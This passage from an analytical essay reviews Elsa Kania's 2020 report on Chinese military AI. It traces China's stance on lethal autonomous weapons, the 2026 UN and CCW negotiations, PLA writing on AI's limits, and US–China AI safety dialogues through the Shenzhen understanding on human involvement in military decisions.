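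Under the 2022 paper, the loitering munition could count as acceptable with its abort link, provided the link works and the operator uses the weapon lawfully. Without the link, it fails the requirement that people can suspend it at any time, but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it distinguishes targets and does not learn. The paper therefore puts it in neither group. This is still stricter than the position in 2018, when China set no conditions for weapons outside its definition.

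Four years after Kania and others had pointed out how little the five characteristics covered, Chinese diplomats used them again, which makes confusion a less likely explanation. The diplomats may have meant to keep the ban narrow, or been unable to get other parts of the government to agree to anything broader.

Other proposals would prohibit much more. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Türk's ban would cover a version of the munition that targeted soldiers, even with a working abort link, while China's paper could allow it.

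### Votes and summits

China has been cautious about supporting particular texts. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it and China abstained.

By 2026 the United States had come to oppose negotiating an instrument on LAWS. On October 29 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to begin those negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favor, 5 against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and 9 abstentions. China did not vote against the resolution, but Løvold does not say whether it voted in favor or abstained.

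China's record at the international summits on responsible AI in the military is also mixed. China and the United States both endorsed the "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, although about 60 countries did. Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

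These documents are not legally binding, so signing them would have earned China good publicity with little commitment. Its refusals are therefore hard to explain if good publicity is mainly what it wants. One possible explanation is that Beijing prefers UN forums, where it has more influence, to summits that American allies organize. Another is that the texts had become specific enough to make the PLA uncomfortable.

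### The talks of 2026

The CCW's members instructed the expert group in 2023 to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature." The Netherlands chaired the work and produced a "rolling text," a draft it revised from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil told the group in September 2025, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that more than 70 states took that view a year later.

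Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines LAWS. The group needs consensus, so China at least did not block it. The chair's 2025 draft had described LAWS as weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. That is much closer to the American definition than to China's five characteristics. If the final text kept this approach, China accepted a far broader description of LAWS than its own, though this does not commit it to banning everything the description covers.

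The agreed text had also lost several safeguards. American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan adds that they also took out language on ethics and on predictable and reliable operation, in a closed meeting on the last day. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The details come from *The Washington Post*, but Xinhua, China's state news agency, tellingly chose to relay them. American resistance lets China appear the more responsible power while giving up little.

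The review conference then opened in Geneva on November 16. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, drafted a mandate for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority supported negotiating a protocol on that timetable. He writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the result agrees with the Associated Press's.

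Russia rejected the word "negotiate," and advocates of a treaty gave up one phrase after another to keep Russian and American support. In the early hours of November 21, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," dropping a reference to prohibitions and restrictions and leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the discussions will run until 2028.

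Neither account of how the mandate was blocked mentions China. This is only weak evidence that China supports a treaty, because in a body that works by consensus, a state with doubts can stay quiet while others object. Real negotiations would have forced China to say whether its ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, but Russia's refusal prevented them.

Kania wrote in 2020 that China's position might evolve as it sought a larger role in global AI governance. That has partly happened. China now says that even the weapons it considers acceptable must remain under human control, and it has let the expert group adopt a common definition. But the weapons it has said it would ban are essentially the same as in 2018, and few if any militaries want them.

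## How dangerous did the report think this was, and how has it figured in the US–China debate?

The UN talks put no binding limits on the weapons China was building, so safety depended largely on how the PLA tested and used them. Kania's two main concerns were that a military trying to catch up may field systems before they are ready, and that one that has not fought recently may expect too much of new technology.

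### Haste and inexperience

Autonomy makes a weapon more complex, and complex systems fail more often, especially when an enemy tries to disrupt them. Target recognition software may work well on a test range, then misread a ship's radar echo when the ship uses jamming or decoys. Finding such faults takes long and varied testing, which a military in a hurry may cut short.

Kania noted that the PLA had published nothing about its testing practices. That is weak evidence of poor testing, because the PLA had several weapons-testing bases and is secretive about most things. Her fear that it would rush AI weapons into use is therefore based mainly on its motives. The only failures she mentions are crashes of Chinese armed drones, which she does not attribute to autonomy.

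China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Kania thought that officers with no firsthand knowledge of the "fog of war" might make mistakes or expect too much of technology. She also found that Chinese analysts tend to exaggerate American intentions and capabilities, which could add to the haste. At the Brookings launch event in May 2020, she described the PLA's wargames and simulations as "attempts to learn without fighting." These exercises can only partly replace experience, since a simulation is unlikely to expose a danger its designers did not foresee.

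Combat experience doesn't guarantee safety either. One of Kania's notes cites a study of the American Patriot air defense system, which shot down a British jet and an American one during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The US military had far more recent combat experience than the PLA and still relied too much on automation, though it could study the accidents and change its procedures.

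Kania also saw signs of caution. She judged the PLA "relatively pragmatic" about the safety and reliability of new technology. A few Chinese military researchers were also writing about the dangers. In January 2019, for example, two authors from the Academy of Military Science and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, discussed the security risks of intelligentized war.

Kania was also concerned that Chinese weapons exports could reach armed forces with little regard for the law of war, and eventually terrorist groups. Her example is the Islamic State's use of drones made by the Chinese company DJI for surveillance and as improvised bombs. Those were consumer drones, so the example shows how easily cheap aircraft spread, which is a different problem from the export of AI weapons.

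### Who stays in the loop

Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was readier than other militaries to remove people from decisions, but this does not establish that it was committed to human control. She expected people to stay in or on the loop in the near term because the technology was limited, a reason that weakens as the technology improves. If human involvement became a liability in battle, she wrote, "operational expediency" could take priority over safety. She extended this warning to other militaries, and doubted that anyone could predict what "the PLA or any military" would do under those conditions.

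The Party's insistence on "absolute command" of the armed forces is a more lasting reason for restraint, but it could also encourage the use of autonomous weapons, because a leader who distrusts junior officers might prefer software that carries out headquarters' instructions exactly. Kania also found that Chinese writers had discussed "meaningful human control," a central phrase in the Western debate, less than American writers had.

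Kania was most confident about nuclear weapons. She thought it "all but certain" that one human, Xi Jinping, would remain in the loop on their use for the foreseeable future. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats that statement as a forerunner of later talks on AI. The statement fits Kania's forecast but was not a binding agreement. As MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, and they negotiated when and how to announce it.

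The statement also covers only the final decision. In a January 2020 interview for *The Diplomat*, *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, Franz-Stefan Gady asked Kania about the dangers to nuclear stability. She mentioned early signs that Chinese researchers might bring AI into early warning, targeting, and command and control. If an AI system falsely detected incoming missiles, Xi would still make the decision, but on false information and with very little time.

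### Does the PLA know what can go wrong?

Some American experts have suggested that Chinese theorists overlook the weaknesses of AI. Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, tested that claim in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* by reading all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023. He found that 132 of them mentioned intelligentization, including 40 on military decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons.

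The writers warned that unmanned weapons might escape control or malfunction because of biased training data, that machines might start a war by striking first, and that fighting might escalate faster than political leaders could respond. They also explained that methods that work in business may fail in war, because civilian AI often learns from large sets of labeled examples, while reconnaissance produces mostly unlabeled data, some of which the enemy has faked. Some writers wanted a human in the loop for legal and ethical reasons.

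Others expected AI to take over much of command. Takagi describes a three-phase scheme in which commanders would first ask a language model about similar past wars. Later, the model would draft whole operational plans from a commander's guidance, and in the last phase AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat. Proponents cited high scores on the US bar exam and other tests to argue that AI could surpass most commanders. Exam scores are poor evidence for this because exams have known answers and don't test how well someone handles an enemy's deception.

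Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's limits but is betting that AI will create new forms of war in which many of those limits no longer matter. One argument is that today's difficulties are like the horse manure that covered London's streets in the early 20th century, a problem that vanished when cars replaced horses. The comparison is weak because a more automated war would make an army more dependent on good data.

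These findings are evidence against the idea that Chinese officers are naive about AI, but they do little to ease Kania's fear that the military would move too fast. A military can understand a risk and still accept it because falling behind seems worse. The hope that a new kind of war will make old problems go away also resembles the unrealistic expectation she worried about.

Takagi's evidence is also limited, because newspaper essays do not show how the PLA tests equipment. He sometimes attributes to "the PLA" what only some of its writers believe. He also wrongly says that intelligentization was not mentioned at the 2017 Party Congress, when Xi used the term in his main address. That mistake does not affect the survey of articles from 2023.

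More recent writing shows no clear move away from human command. In their November 2026 *PLA Daily* article, Zhang and Meng still leave the choice of plan to the commander, with algorithms filtering the data. But the commander may see only what the algorithms select, which would make approving a plan a weaker form of control than it appears.

### Competing and reassuring at once

Kania made ten recommendations to the US government. The first was to understand Chinese military technology better. For this, she wanted intelligence agencies to use public sources more, and she called for large-scale, government-funded translation of Chinese military and technical writing and more training for linguists. She also suggested reviving something like the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

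Kania wanted the US military to keep investing in innovation so that it could compete, starting with basics such as compatible databases, modern computing and skilled staff. She also wanted it to agree with US allies on legal and ethical standards for using AI in war. She thought American officials should keep pointing out where China's conduct contradicted its diplomacy.

The remaining proposals were meant to reduce danger. Washington should be careful about announcing new capabilities, since publicity for the Third Offset might have spurred China on. It should also discuss AI safety and testing with Beijing and maintain contacts between the two militaries. Some of these exchanges could start as "Track 2" meetings of unofficial experts or "Track 1.5" meetings of experts and officials, before moving to formal "Track 1" talks. Kania also thought the major powers shared an interest in keeping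 autonomous weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, perhaps through existing export controls.

These aims are in tension. More American investment can look threatening in Beijing, while reassuring Beijing requires openness that might give away an advantage. Kania's answer was that the US military should explain its intentions, its policies and how it tests AI, but consider the likely reaction before publicizing new weapons. This advice is sensible, if limited, because describing careful testing gives a rival less reason to speed up than unveiling a new weapon does.

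Yet good testing makes weapons more effective as well as safer. If American engineers taught the PLA how to find faults in target recognition software, Chinese missiles might become better at hitting the intended ship as well as avoiding the wrong one. Kania called for sharing best practices but did not specify limits. One workable limit would be to exchange general methods and accident procedures while withholding test data and results for particular weapons.

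### "AI" is not a weapons system

Three months before the report came out, Kania told Gady that she was "absolutely exhausted" by talk of an AI arms race. She said AI "is not a weapons system" but a broad technology that also has civilian uses. American and Chinese researchers were still working together extensively. She also feared the phrase distracted people from economic growth and innovation, which she saw as the foundation of long-term competition.

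Kania's objection is convincing for AI as a whole, since two countries can both gain from better medical software, whereas only one can have more missiles than the other. It is less convincing for the weapons her report covers, because her advice on announcements assumes that each military reacts to what the other seems to be building, which is how arms races usually work. She acknowledged the military rivalry and, in the report, called it a "fight to innovate."

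People still describe the US–China competition in AI as a race, despite Kania's objection to that language. Lonergan quotes President Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins," and describes the competition as fierce, "or even an 'arms race.'"

### The launch event and an Indian summary

Brookings launched the papers in its China technology series with a webinar on May 8, 2020. Tarun Chhabra, a fellow at Brookings and CSET, moderated Kania's panel on technological competition. He asked her what the PLA wanted from AI, how much progress it had made and what obstacles it faced. He did not ask about human control of weapons or her proposals for talks with China, so the discussion covered her points about competition more than her warnings.

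Kania expected AI to have some of its earliest effects in cyber and psychological operations rather than on the battlefield. Another panelist, Michael Brown, directed the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. He called the rivalry a "superpower marathon" and thought it was too late to contain China the way the United States had contained the Soviet Union. He wanted more basic research but thought that moving American business and capital markets away from short-term thinking was more important and harder.

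The Centre for Joint Warfare Studies (CENJOWS) in New Delhi made narrower use of the report that November. Its three-page note, *Chinese AI Weapons*, links to Kania's paper and reproduces much of her material on Chinese weapons and research almost word for word. The note keeps her warning about disinformation and her finding that there was no direct evidence of a fielded "AI weapon," but leaves out the PLA definition needed to understand that finding.

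The note omits Kania's discussion of accidents, human control and diplomacy, along with all ten of her recommendations. Someone who read only the Indian version would see a list of Chinese programs but not learn that she wanted talks with the PLA. India's military had an obvious interest in the list because India has a disputed border with China. Neither the note nor the webinar is evidence that the report changed any government's policy.

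### Threat, hype or shared danger

Those who see a pressing threat do not have to prove that China leads in AI overall. In a war over Taiwan, the PLA would be fighting close to home and might need only enough cheap, fairly reliable unmanned systems to exhaust the island's air defenses and supply a landing force. Kania raised both uses at the Brookings event as part of a worst-case scenario. Because the PLA is so secretive, its opponents might not learn how well these systems worked until the war began.

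Takagi argues from history that the threat should be taken seriously. In 1940, France had more and better tanks than Germany but used them mainly to support infantry. Germany grouped its tanks in armored divisions and broke through in the Ardennes. A military with better ideas about how to use AI could likewise defeat one with better AI.

One argument that the threat is exaggerated is that a weapon needs more than an algorithm. The PLA lacks combat data and is still trying to recruit and train enough technical staff, and writing essays about future war is easier than building the weapons. Takagi offers a historical example that supports this side too. In the 1920s, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers argued that bombing cities could win a war by itself. But in the Second World War, enemies developed radar and anti-aircraft guns, and no country surrendered because of bombing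 alone. Exaggerating China's progress could also do harm if it leads the United States to rush its own weapons into service.

Kania told Gady that she began her research because she thought American officials consistently underestimated China, but that she had since also seen "fatalism" and overestimation. Defense Secretary James Mattis warned in 2018 that the United States was falling behind in AI. Kania thought it was "far too soon to call," though the US military still appeared to be ahead.

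Others worry most about accidents, a danger that does not depend on which country is ahead. An unmanned Chinese boat, even one with primitive software, could mistake an American destroyer for a target and fire. Neither government would have wanted a fight, but American commanders would have to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

Lonergan argues that bringing AI into the forces and decisions of two nuclear powers creates new risks of instability, and notes that China acknowledged the danger of "strategic miscalculation" in its 2021 paper on military AI. Similarly, Kania told Gady that if nobody can tell how autonomous a weapon is, each side may misjudge the other's strength and intentions.

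This is the most secure of the three positions because it holds whether the PLA is strong or weak. But it supports only modest measures, because a shared fear of accidents does not let either government inspect the other's software, and both may still prefer a risky weapon to a military disadvantage.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US–China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went poorly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, they focused on military uses. The United States sent technical experts led by Seth Center of the State Department and Chhabra, who had moderated Kania's 2020 panel and by then worked at the White House. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted toward politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw dialogue on AI partly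 as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw it as a specialized channel for managing risk.

A civilian AI model did much to revive the talks. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and withheld the model from general release. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

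American commentators disagreed about what to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements to place some limits on both countries' AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested a crisis mechanism with "red lines" on subjects that included autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas went too far for governments that trusted each other so little. They proposed that technical experts regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing a few specific risks, without bargaining over concessions. Their proposal is close to Kania's on testing, but their starting list leaves out autonomous weapons and covers hacking, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure.

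Unofficial contacts also continued. In August, representatives of Chinese agencies and think tanks met Americans, including members of the Asia Society, in Beijing for the third round of a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. The agenda included AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Kania had recommended this kind of meeting, though its subject was much broader than weapons.

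In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

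Trump and Xi approved a channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit later that month. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The second agreement is closer to Kania's proposal for contacts between the militaries. A military crisis line could help after an accident like the one with the unmanned boat, but only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

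Lonergan classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They have no verification or enforcement and do not limit what either country can build, so they are not arms control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that shortly before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said a dialogue there would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Sharing testing methods was one of Kania's main proposals in 2020, but she meant military AI.

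After Shenzhen, Bessent announced a broader understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two descriptions he gave of it. One was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

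The difference matters for autonomous weapons. A rule for *any* military decision could require a person to take part each time a drone selects a target, while a rule for *major operations* could let a general order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike, watching with the power to stop it, or only giving the original order. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The quoted wording comes from a television interview with Bessent, not a joint text.

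On Monday of the same week, before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centers. Bessent insisted that the US–China rivalry would not affect the understanding on human involvement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
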